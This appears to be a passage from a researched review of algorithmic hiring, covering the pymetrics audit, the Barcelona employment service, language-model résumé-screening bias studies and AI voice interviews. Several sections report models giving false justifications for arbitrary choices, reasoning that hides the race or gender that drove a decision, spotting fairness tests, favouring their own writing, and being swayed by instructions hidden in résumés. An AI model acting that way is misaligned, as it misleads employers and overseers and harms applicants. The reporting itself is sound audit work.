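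On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues treat this as a rejection, which is reasonable when a position attracts an average of 2,404 applications, too many to read. But they couldn't see what employers did next, and some clients received finer grades than a yes or no. The researchers cite a study with smaller applicant pools in which people ranked in the bottom half made the shortlist 18–31% of the time.

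### How pooled figures hide disparities

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.90 (52.5 ÷ 58.3), which is above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

But an employer hires for one job at a time, and the US guidelines apply to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for every position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to attribute to chance, after correcting for the hundreds of positions tested.

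| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to them | Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.87% | 30.70% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.74% | 18.53% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.56% | 2.03% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.82% | 1.09% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to positions where the system discriminated against their group, although the researchers' summary for Stanford HAI describes it as the share of applicants. The share of applicants is higher because someone who sends three applications, one of them to an affected position, counts as an affected applicant even though only a third of her applications are affected.

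If Black applicants had been recommended for the affected positions at the same rate as the most-recommended group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward, about 7% of all they sent. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications. Neither of the earlier figures is the share of Black applicants who lost a recommendation.

Black applicants sent a quarter of their applications to the tenth of positions where the test found adverse impact on them. The share of applications is larger than the share of positions partly because the test is more likely to flag positions with many applicants, where a gap is easier to distinguish from chance. Adverse impact on Black applicants also varied by occupation, appearing in 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions but only 2 of 64 sales positions.

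An invented example shows how pooling can mislead. Suppose a vendor screens for two jobs:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 1.0 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 (30%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 0.6 |
| Both together | 270 of 400 (67.5%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | 1.0 |

Black applicants do best in the pooled row only because more of them applied for the job where the algorithm recommends nearly everyone. They have no advantage in either job, and they are at a serious disadvantage in the finance job.

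Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that the real data roughly followed a pattern of over-selecting a group for some jobs and under-selecting it for others. That pattern can't fully explain why pooling hid the disparity, since only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants. Pooling probably also mixed the affected positions with a much larger number where the gaps were small.

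Race was missing for about 60% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this led them to undercount affected positions and people. They are probably right, but the ratios could be too high or too low if people who report their race play the games differently from those who don't. Many of the jobs were outside the US, and London was the most common city, so an American guideline can serve as a benchmark for these positions but doesn't always legally apply to them.

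Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, and that the models learned from workforces that weren't very diverse. In one game, applicants pop balloons to show how much risk they will take, and a person who has been poor may reasonably be more careful. But the study has no evidence of cause and no data on job performance. An employer might be able to justify the gap if careful players do a particular job worse, but if they don't, the employer is rejecting capable applicants.

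It is also unclear whether recruiters would have done better. Bommasani and colleagues note that Kline and colleagues found discrimination against Black names at about 7% of the jobs in their experiment on large employers. That result is hard to compare with the pymetrics gaps, because the experiment used matched fictitious applicants, while the pymetrics gaps are between real people who played the games differently.

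### What pymetrics and its auditors found

In an earlier analysis, researchers from pymetrics found no differences between groups large enough to warrant scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues found much the same when they pooled the data, so the disagreement is over the right unit to test. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers had also inspected seven models and confirmed that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. A model can meet that constraint on its training data and still produce a gap between groups among later applicants.

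Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond when Fortune asked for comment on the new findings (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*). However, pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* presents a July 2025 audit by BABL AI, which covers the current product and applications from 2024. In that audit, Black applicants had the highest selection rate, at 59.0%, compared with 57.1% for white applicants and 53.9% for Asian applicants.

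The product may have improved since 2022. But the audit gives only one pooled rate per group, which New York's audit rule appears to allow. The warehouse example shows that a group can come first in pooled figures and still do badly in particular jobs. Race was also unknown for 317,513 people, about two-thirds of the total. Harver could settle the question by publishing results for each position.

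### When every employer says no

Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one company. Few people applied to two companies that used the same model, but those who did got the same score at both. More often, different models scored an applicant on the same game results, because pymetrics kept those results and reused them for up to 330 days. One bad session could therefore affect a person's applications to every pymetrics client for most of a year.

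Systemic rejection means that a person is rejected for every position they applied to. Some of this happens by chance. If 41.8% of applicants are rejected for each of four positions, and the decisions are unrelated, the chance of being rejected for all four is 0.418⁴, or about 3%. In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions were not recommended for any of them.

This calculation is rough because some positions reject far more people than others. Someone who applies to four positions that each reject 60% has a 13% chance of failing at all of them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore calculated a separate figure for each applicant:

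expected chance of systemic rejection = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃ × *r*₄

Here *r*₁ is the rejection rate at the first position the person applied to, *r*₂ the rate at the second, and so on. They averaged these figures across applicants to get a baseline, the rate they would expect if decisions at different positions were independent. The observed rate was above this baseline no matter how many applications people had sent.

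The paper's most quoted figure is that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected by all ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so 4% is about 21 people. The result for four applications is more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people. But fewer than 2% of all applicants applied to four or more pymetrics positions, and 84% applied to just one. The data don't show how these applicants fared with employers that used other vendors.

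A person who is badly suited to one job may also be badly suited to similar ones, and would then be rejected repeatedly even by careful employers who decide independently. The baseline does not account for this.

Bommasani and colleagues used data from the 108 large employers that Kline and colleagues tested to check whether ordinary hiring produces the same pattern. They treated résumés with the same name and other test traits as one applicant. Among applicants with four applications, 28.9% got no callback, compared with the 33.3% expected if employers decided independently. Across all numbers of applications, the results were close to what independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the extra rejections in the pymetrics data may be specific to centralised algorithmic screening.

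The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally attractive, which left no consistently weak candidates for employers to agree about. Real applicants differ, and recruiters working independently would probably reject some of them repeatedly too. A fairer comparison would follow real people who apply to employers with separate screening systems. Without that comparison and data on job performance, nobody can say how many of the systemic rejections were false rejections or how many were due to the shared vendor.

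### Would applying more widely help?

Software gives the same answer to the same input, so researchers can find out whether it would have recommended people for jobs they never applied for. Bommasani and colleagues picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run them through 495 models, which produced results for 939 of them. The least successful of the 939 would still have received recommendations from 52 models, about a tenth of the total.

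Nobody applies for 495 jobs, many of them in other countries or professions, so the researchers limited each person to models linked to their real choices. If Ann applied to a bank, and another of the bank's applicants also applied to an insurer, the insurer's model went on Ann's list. The average list had 145 models. When the researchers drew models at random from these lists, a person needed 25 of them to bring the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Each success would be only a recommendation, and the applicant would still face a recruiter and an interview.

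Bana advises job seekers to vary the kinds of employer they apply to, since more applications through the same vendor may not lead to a new evaluation. She advises employers to let a random group of applicants past the software and see how they do.

### Different people, same number of jobs

Creel and Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer is not usually morally wrong, because someone rejected for a silly reason can apply elsewhere. They are concerned that the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, can arbitrarily exclude a person from a broad range of opportunities.

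A shared algorithm doesn't by itself reduce the number of people who get work. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, give the example of firms that take turns hiring from a shared ranking. The first firm takes the top candidate and the next takes the runner-up. If there are two jobs and three candidates, one person is left without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking, but using different algorithms changes who that is.

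One small exception arises when every firm pursues the same few top scorers. Some firms will waste interviews on people who take jobs elsewhere, possibly leaving their own posts unfilled. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that firms sharing an algorithm can do much better if they account for this competition than if they all interview the top scorers.

The same number of rejections may still do more harm if they fall on the same people for a long time. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm makes this more likely, because a decent one would update its ranking as people gained experience or credentials. Their argument is reasonable for someone who spends a year in a new job, but pymetrics reused game results for 330 days, longer than most job searches, and an applicant could not improve them in that time by taking a course. If long unemployment then deters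 other employers, as some of the résumé experiments found, the early rejections would lead to later ones.

Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that discrimination might be easier to find and correct when firms share an algorithm, because who gets hired depends directly on one ranking. When firms use different algorithms, who gets hired depends on how the rankings combine and which firm hires first.

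### When a better algorithm leads to worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that two firms can end up with worse staff overall when both use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than either firm's recruiter.

In their model, each firm ranks the same candidates with some error. The firms then hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Suppose there are three candidates, evenly spaced in ability, and a recruiter's ranking becomes half as likely with every pair it puts in the wrong order. The recruiter then ranks the best candidate first 57.1% of the time. An algorithm that makes slightly fewer errors might do so 59.5% of the time. The model gives these results:

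| Both firms use | Best two candidates hired | Best candidate left without a job |
|---|---|---|
| Their own recruiters | 59.9% | 11.6% |
| The shared algorithm | 59.5% | 12.9% |

When the shared algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate last, both firms pass her over. If the firms used separate recruiters, the second might still notice her after the first missed her. But neither firm will unilaterally go back to its recruiter, because in this example each does better with the algorithm whatever the other does.

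The loss is small, and if the algorithm improves slightly, so that it ranks the best candidate first 61% of the time, the two firms do better by sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates the largest possible loss in a related model, also concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that employers could in principle keep the benefit of separate opinions by averaging the scores of several algorithms, but are unsure whether this is practical.

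### An audit of Barcelona's employment service

Pooled figures can mislead even when people do much of the screening. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment service, which draws up shortlists for local employers. Its analysts turn each vacancy into keywords and filters, search for candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue, and choose a shortlist from the results. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

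Overall, women did about as well as men. They made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could be due to chance. The gaps appeared when Galdón-Clavell split the shortlisting rates by type of job:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
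| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

There was no significant gap between women and men in jobs paying under €15,000. The vacancies matched to women had a minimum salary €1,147 lower on average than those matched to men, and women's were also lower within 15 of 20 sectors. Among people aged 46 to 55, the service shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men.

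The audit can't show whether the software or the staff caused these gaps. TalentClue's vendor did not disclose how the platform matches and ranks people, and the service kept no record of the analysts' keywords or their reasons for leaving someone out. Analysts could filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The audit also had no data on candidates' skills or experience, so some of the gaps could reflect differences in qualifications.

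Nobody aged 55 or over appears in the data, although they make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The service may not have reached them, it may have screened them out, or someone may have removed them from the dataset before the audit. The available records don't show which.

The gender gap in shortlisting shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, probably because more people were competing for each vacancy. Halving both men's and women's rates would by itself have cut the gap to about 3.3 points. The gap shrank further than that, so women's chances relative to men's seem to have improved, though no one at the service had documented any attempt to improve them.

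## Do language models judge résumés fairly and accurately?

Unlike Amazon's tool and the pymetrics models, a language model doesn't need to learn from a particular employer's records. An employer can give it a résumé and a job advert and get a judgement straight away. The model therefore doesn't copy one company's past recruiters. But its judgement depends on its training text and its developer's later adjustments, which the employer usually can't inspect.

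Most audits of recent models find small differences by race and gender, more often in favour of women and Black applicants than against them. Many models also overlook missing qualifications, and some judge the same résumé differently if its layout changes or it comes second in a list.

### Two ways to screen with a language model

In the first method, a model turns each document into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that roughly captures its meaning. Software then measures how similar the advert's numbers are to the résumé's:

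similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the advert's numbers, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the résumé's, and the length of *a* is √(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + …). If the advert is (3, 4) and the résumé is (4, 3), the similarity is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. The applicant's name is part of the text, so a different name might change the résumé's numbers to (4.2, 2.8) and lower the similarity to 0.94. Real embeddings have far more numbers, but a different name can still lower the similarity, so a résumé can fall in the ranking even though its qualifications haven't changed.

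In the second method, the employer writes a prompt that asks the model for a score, a ranking or a yes-or-no answer. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) reviews one system that looks up the criteria recruiters use, then scores five parts of the résumé, including skills, work experience and education.

A model's scores can follow a fairly simple rule. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found that a weighted sum of candidates' attributes explained 90% of the variation in scores from Google's Gemini 2.0. Having less experience than the job required lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, the largest penalty for any attribute, while having more than required raised it by only 0.07.

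### Early audits pointed in different directions

Wilson and Caliskan tested the embedding method with three open models in a 2024 study, which they describe in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025). They added names typical of Black or white men and women to 554 résumés, compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions, and selected the most similar 10% for each job. Across 27 tests, one for each model in each of nine occupations, white names did better in 85.1% and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%, and Black men's names never did better than white men's.

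The 85.1% is the share of tests in which white names had a statistically significant advantage, not the size of that advantage. With this many résumés, even a small advantage can be statistically significant. The models tested were general-purpose ones, not hiring products.

In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), An, Huang, Lin and Tai describe prompting five language models to score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. All five scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men with otherwise identical résumés, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower.

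Even small differences on a 100-point scale can change who advances, because many applicants score close to any sensible cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants, a Black man would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to advance than a white man, and a Black woman 1.7 points more likely.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used real applications from 801 people who wanted to teach in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and had eight language models rate each version from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women and minority applicants moderately higher.

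The researchers ran further tests only on GPT-3.5. The pattern persisted when they reworded the prompt, told the model to follow anti-discrimination rules or removed the interview transcripts. It also persisted when they replaced the racially diverse district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

### The reversal across model generations

The largest comparison of models is *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), by Gao, Jiang and Yan. They took about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of fictitious applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair were identical except that one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black one. Each of 14 models judged every applicant separately, answering yes or no to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

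In most of the 24,024 pairs, a model gave both applicants the same answer, so only the split decisions affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, said yes to only the white applicant in 953 pairs and to only the Black applicant in 443:

gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

The table shows half of the models. A minus sign means that the model favoured Black applicants.

| Model and release date | Applicants advanced | Only the white applicant advanced | Only the Black applicant advanced | Gap (points) |
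|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b, August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

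Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black applicants, though two of those results were weak enough to be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The other four showed no clear gap. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. The other two showed no clear gap.

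All the racial gaps easily pass the four-fifths rule. But GPT-3.5-turbo rejected so few people that a small relative gap in acceptances meant a larger one in rejections. It rejected about 8% of white applicants and 10% of Black applicants, so Black applicants were roughly a quarter more likely to be rejected.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first trained models not to favour white and male applicants, overcorrected, and then moved closer to neutral. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their comparison includes only one model from before the correction. Other audits of GPT-3.5 found different results from theirs. An and colleagues found that it favoured women, and Gaebler and colleagues found that it favoured women and minorities. Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, found no clear bias by race or gender.

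There is better evidence that later models don't generally favour white names. But Gao and colleagues don't report their racial results separately for men and women, so an average for all Black applicants could hide a penalty for Black men like the one An and colleagues found.

### Why audits disagree

Audits often differ in the model, the prompt and the applications at once, so it is hard to tell which caused a different result. Results for GPT-3.5 show that the choice of model can't explain all the differences between audits.

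Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that asking older models to explain their answers made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate. The same models were more likely to hire women than men but mostly suggested lower pay for women, so which group appears to be favoured can depend on whether a model is asked about hiring or pay.

Realistic details can also bring out a bias that a simple test misses. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks told models not to discriminate, and the racial gaps almost disappeared in a simple test. When they added Meta's name, location and description of its culture, the gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 points in Mistral Small and to between 6 and 9 points in three commercial models, always in favour of Black applicants. Asking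 the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but deleting it made little difference. However, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in job adverts led some open models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led some to rate them lower.

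The way a model compares applicants can also affect its judgments. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five recent models 40,726 requests to judge applications for jobs, loans and emergency medical care. The models rated applications, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 comparisons between racial groups showed a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the job rankings, being listed first raised an applicant by an average of 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any demographic effect they measured.

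The models declared a tie every time the four applications differed only in name, and also when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. In open-ended answers, they identified the applications that differed only in name as a test of fairness 89% of the time. A tie in such an obvious test is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat applicants with different qualifications, so the researchers disguised the comparison by mixing stronger and weaker applications. The models volunteered that these were fairness tests only 2% of the time.

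Some audits create apparent bias by forbidding ties. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), Chen and Xiao made models choose between equally qualified applicants and got an impact ratio of 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination. The models were mostly choosing whichever résumé came first, and the apparent discrimination vanished when ties were allowed. But an employer that needs a strict ranking can't allow ties, so a real applicant may still lose a place because of the order of the résumés.

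### Correcting a model from the inside

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. As a language model reads, it represents the text as numbers called activations, and some combinations of these numbers differ consistently between text about Black and white people. The researchers found this difference by averaging the activations for each group and subtracting one average from the other. They then moved every applicant to the midpoint:

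new activations = old activations − (applicant's position − midpoint) × direction

If Black applicants average 3 along this direction and white applicants average 1, the correction sets everyone to 2. The model can no longer use that difference, but it can still use the other information in the résumé. The researchers did the same for gender.

The correction reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every test and usually to under 1. It also worked when the résumé had no name but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college, a detail that had made the uncorrected models favour the applicant. But it lowered the models' general knowledge scores by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

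An employer that rents a commercial model usually can't make such a correction because it has no access to the model's activations. It also can't rely on the model's explanations to reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the applicant's race or gender, and race and gender never appeared in its written reasoning.

### Do the models pick the better candidate?

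A model can treat every group equally and still choose badly. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested this with pairs of résumés in which one was better by design. They wrote a résumé that met an advert's requirements, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. The models could choose either résumé or decline to choose. These are the shares of pairs in which a model picked the better one:

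| Model | One qualification differs | Three differ | Adapted from real résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 70% | 93% | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 92% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 43% |

The last column averages the results for pairs that differ by one, two or three qualifications. Most of the errors in the main test were failures to choose, and only about one in ten of GPT-5's errors was a choice of the worse résumé. A failure to choose takes some extra time if a recruiter then reads both résumés, but a capable applicant loses an interview if the software treats "no clear winner" as a rejection.

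When the researchers forced the models to choose between equally qualified applicants, they tended to choose white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. The models sometimes justified an arbitrary choice with a false reason, such as better formatting.

In this test, the better candidate is the one who meets more of the advert's requirements. A model can therefore do well on the test and still exclude good workers, for example by choosing a graduate because the advert requires a degree that the job doesn't need.

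In a 2026 audit, *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb compared six ways of asking four open models to judge 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. Scores from 0 to 100 reflected changes in qualifications best, while yes-or-no answers often did not reflect them. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72 to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications, but the model still shortlisted the applicant every time. When asked to check each qualification separately, the models detected between 26% and 87% of the missing ones.

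An employer also can't use one model's cut-off score for another. The cut-off that best matched the model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

When these models compared two résumés, they favoured the second. Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the stronger résumé 58% more often when it came second, and chose it less than half the time when it came first. The two audits above found the opposite, an advantage for the résumé shown first, so employers can't fix the problem with a standard adjustment. They can instead have the model judge each pair in both orders, or score each applicant separately.

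Scoring applicants separately doesn't make the results stable, though. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), Chen and Xiao rewrote résumés without changing the qualifications. They made them longer, turned bullet points into paragraphs, polished the prose or imitated the errors software makes when extracting text from a document. Between 28% and 46% of comparisons between two candidates then came out differently, though some only shifted between a tie and a narrow preference. The models were small enough for an employer to run on its own computers, and a large commercial model may be steadier.

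Roy and colleagues found no significant effect of names on average, but otherwise identical applicants could get very different scores. When two qualifications were missing, GPT-OSS-120B gave Pooja Nadar 55 and Pooja Duraisamy 78. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction, so this looks more like noise than bias against a group, though noise can still harm individual applicants. Instructions hidden in a résumé could also sway the models, unless the system clearly separated the applicant's text from the employer's instructions.

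Models have improved at matching résumés to jobs. On real résumés labelled as suitable or unsuitable for a job, GPT-3.5-turbo ranked a suitable one above an unsuitable one about 80% of the time, according to Iso and colleagues, and later models about 90% of the time. But none of these audits followed applicants into jobs, so their results can't be compared with the 0.42 predictive validity of structured interviews, or used to estimate how many of the people a model rejects would have done the work well.

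### What a résumé reveals without a name

Deleting names doesn't stop a model from inferring an applicant's background, just as it didn't hide gender from the simpler models described in the section on Amazon. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao wrote 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. The résumés had no names, and all listed the same language. They changed only a short section on community work, activities and interests, which hinted that the applicant was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese.

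Nine open models identified the intended group 76% of the time. They were always right when the clue was explicit. When it was faint, the best model was right 69% of the time and the worst 9%, and the models often guessed a group instead of answering that the group was unclear.

Yet this information hardly affected the screening scores. The average difference between minority and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100. Most of the models shortlisted everyone, so the yes-or-no decisions were little help in detecting bias. A model that can infer someone's background doesn't necessarily use it, but Karvonen and Marks's test with colleges shows that some do in some settings. An employer could delete the activities section, but would also lose evidence such as experience running a community organisation.

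### Models that favour their own writing

Many applicants now write their résumés with the same kinds of model that employers use to screen them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether this affects who gets shortlisted. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI tools were common, had seven models rewrite them without changing the content, and asked each model to choose between versions.

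Most models strongly preferred their own version of a résumé to the human-written one. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The difference was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Preferences between one model's writing and another's were less consistent.

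Xu and colleagues more than halved a model's preference for its own writing over human writing, either by telling the model to ignore where the text came from or by combining its vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing.

The advantage is smaller when everyone uses AI and the employer also sees the applicant's record. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine of them score the results from 1 to 10. The largest average gain from using a particular writing model was 0.45 points when the evaluators saw only the letter, and 0.12 when they also saw the CV. By comparison, the stronger candidates' CVs scored 2.25 points higher than the weaker candidates'.

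Some models still gave extra points to their own letters when they could see the CV. DeepSeek V4 Flash added 0.22, while Claude Haiku 4.5 added nothing. In the worst combination of models, the choice of writing tool pushed about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates below weaker ones. Two small models that run free on a laptop consistently did worst, so applicants who can't pay for a better tool may be at a disadvantage. Pagan and colleagues attribute most of the effect to style, such as readability and how closely a letter matches the advert, rather than to a hidden signature.

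### Degrees, colleges, disabilities and career gaps

Language models could help people whom older filters exclude, because a model can read about an applicant's experience instead of checking for a single credential. Whether they do depends partly on the job advert. Castleman and colleagues found that models picked the better candidate 85% of the time when the résumés differed in education and 81% when they differed in soft skills such as curiosity. Recruiters also find a missing degree easier to spot than a missing personal quality.

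The college named on a résumé can also affect a model's score. Iso and colleagues replaced the colleges on résumés with Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges, women's colleges or little-known ones. The college affected scores in more occupations than race or gender did. The share of occupations affected rose from 20% to 40% between two recent versions of Meta's Llama. In the newest Llama and GPT models, average scores for Ivy League graduates and those of historically Black or women's colleges differed by less than 0.04 points on a ten-point scale. But the statistical method shrinks small effects towards zero, so the true differences may be somewhat larger.

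The evidence on disability is more worrying. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) tested models on candidates for jobs such as cashier and software developer who were identical except in their answer to a question about disability. The models consistently favoured those who said they had no disability, even over those who declined to answer. Employers often collect this information on a voluntary form to monitor diversity, so they can avoid the problem by not giving the form to the model. That won't help applicants whose résumés reveal a disability.

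*BiasLab* (2026) found that ten models' answers all leaned towards the view that people with a career gap perform as well as those without one. This is more encouraging than a filter that rejects everyone who has been out of work for six months. But the study measured answers about such people in general, and a model whose answers favour equal treatment can still mark down a particular résumé. A better test would give models résumés that differ only in the length of the gap, as Kroft and colleagues did with employers.

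## Do AI-run and AI-scored interviews help or deter applicants?

Unlike a language model that screens résumés, an AI interviewer can ask applicants about things they didn't write down. It also costs so little to run that an employer can interview hundreds of people instead of the few recruiters have time to meet. In three studies, AI gave employers better information about the applicants who took part. But in two of those studies most applicants didn't complete the interview, and the software may misjudge people whose speech it transcribes badly.

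Employers use AI in interviews in three main ways:

- An AI holds a live conversation with the applicant, and a recruiter judges it.
- The applicant records answers in an asynchronous interview, and software scores them.
- An AI interviews the applicant and produces a report, which recruiters read along with the résumé.

### AI as the interviewer

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) tested live AI interviews on about 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide of up to 14 topics and could ask follow-up questions. Each AI call began with a statement that the interviewer was an AI and that a human would make the hiring decision. After the interview, applicants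 took a language and reasoning test, and a recruiter decided whether to offer them a job.

Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to get an offer. In an earlier version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) gave the detailed results, as shares of everyone assigned to each interviewer:

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.7% | 9.7% |
| Started the job | 5.6% | 6.6% |
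| Still employed a month later | 4.6% | 5.4% |

The AI group therefore had 18% more people start work and 17% more still employed after a month. The extra starts explain the higher employment after a month, because about 82% of those who started in both groups were still there by then. Among everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started, retention was 6% higher for people interviewed by an AI. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports this 6% as applying only to people who started.

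The 2025 version judged the quality of hires mainly by whether people started and stayed. The 2026 version adds that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive, which makes it less likely that the AI was letting weaker applicants through. The 2025 version stresses that AI interviews produced more relevant information, while the 2026 version stresses consistency, since the AI followed the interview guide more closely than recruiters did but still adapted to each applicant. In the 2025 data, half of the AI interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones.

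Two other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain. Recruiters ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet some requirement, such as living close enough, while the AI ended about 7% early for such reasons. Some applicants whom a recruiter would have cut off may have gone on to interview well. Recruiters also judged the applicants they had interviewed, but judged AI-interviewed applicants from a recording and transcript. They gave the AI-led interviews slightly higher scores, then relied less on those scores and more on the language test. An employer might get some of the same benefit by having one recruiter ask the questions and another judge the answers.

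The AI group received about 400 more offers than it would have at the human group's rate. These extra offers probably didn't come at other applicants' expense, because the firm had a steady demand for workers and made offers to applicants above a quality bar. An employer with a fixed number of vacancies would mostly have hired different people rather than more people. Jabarian, who took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment business of PSG's parent group after the experiment, told Chicago Booth that voice AI is currently best suited to structured jobs with many applicants.

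### How applicants reacted to the AI

Of the applicants who chose an interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Convenience was probably a large part of the reason, because the AI was available at any time, including straight after the invitation. The AI also called people who hadn't answered the invitation, explained the process and asked them to choose, which may have nudged some towards it.

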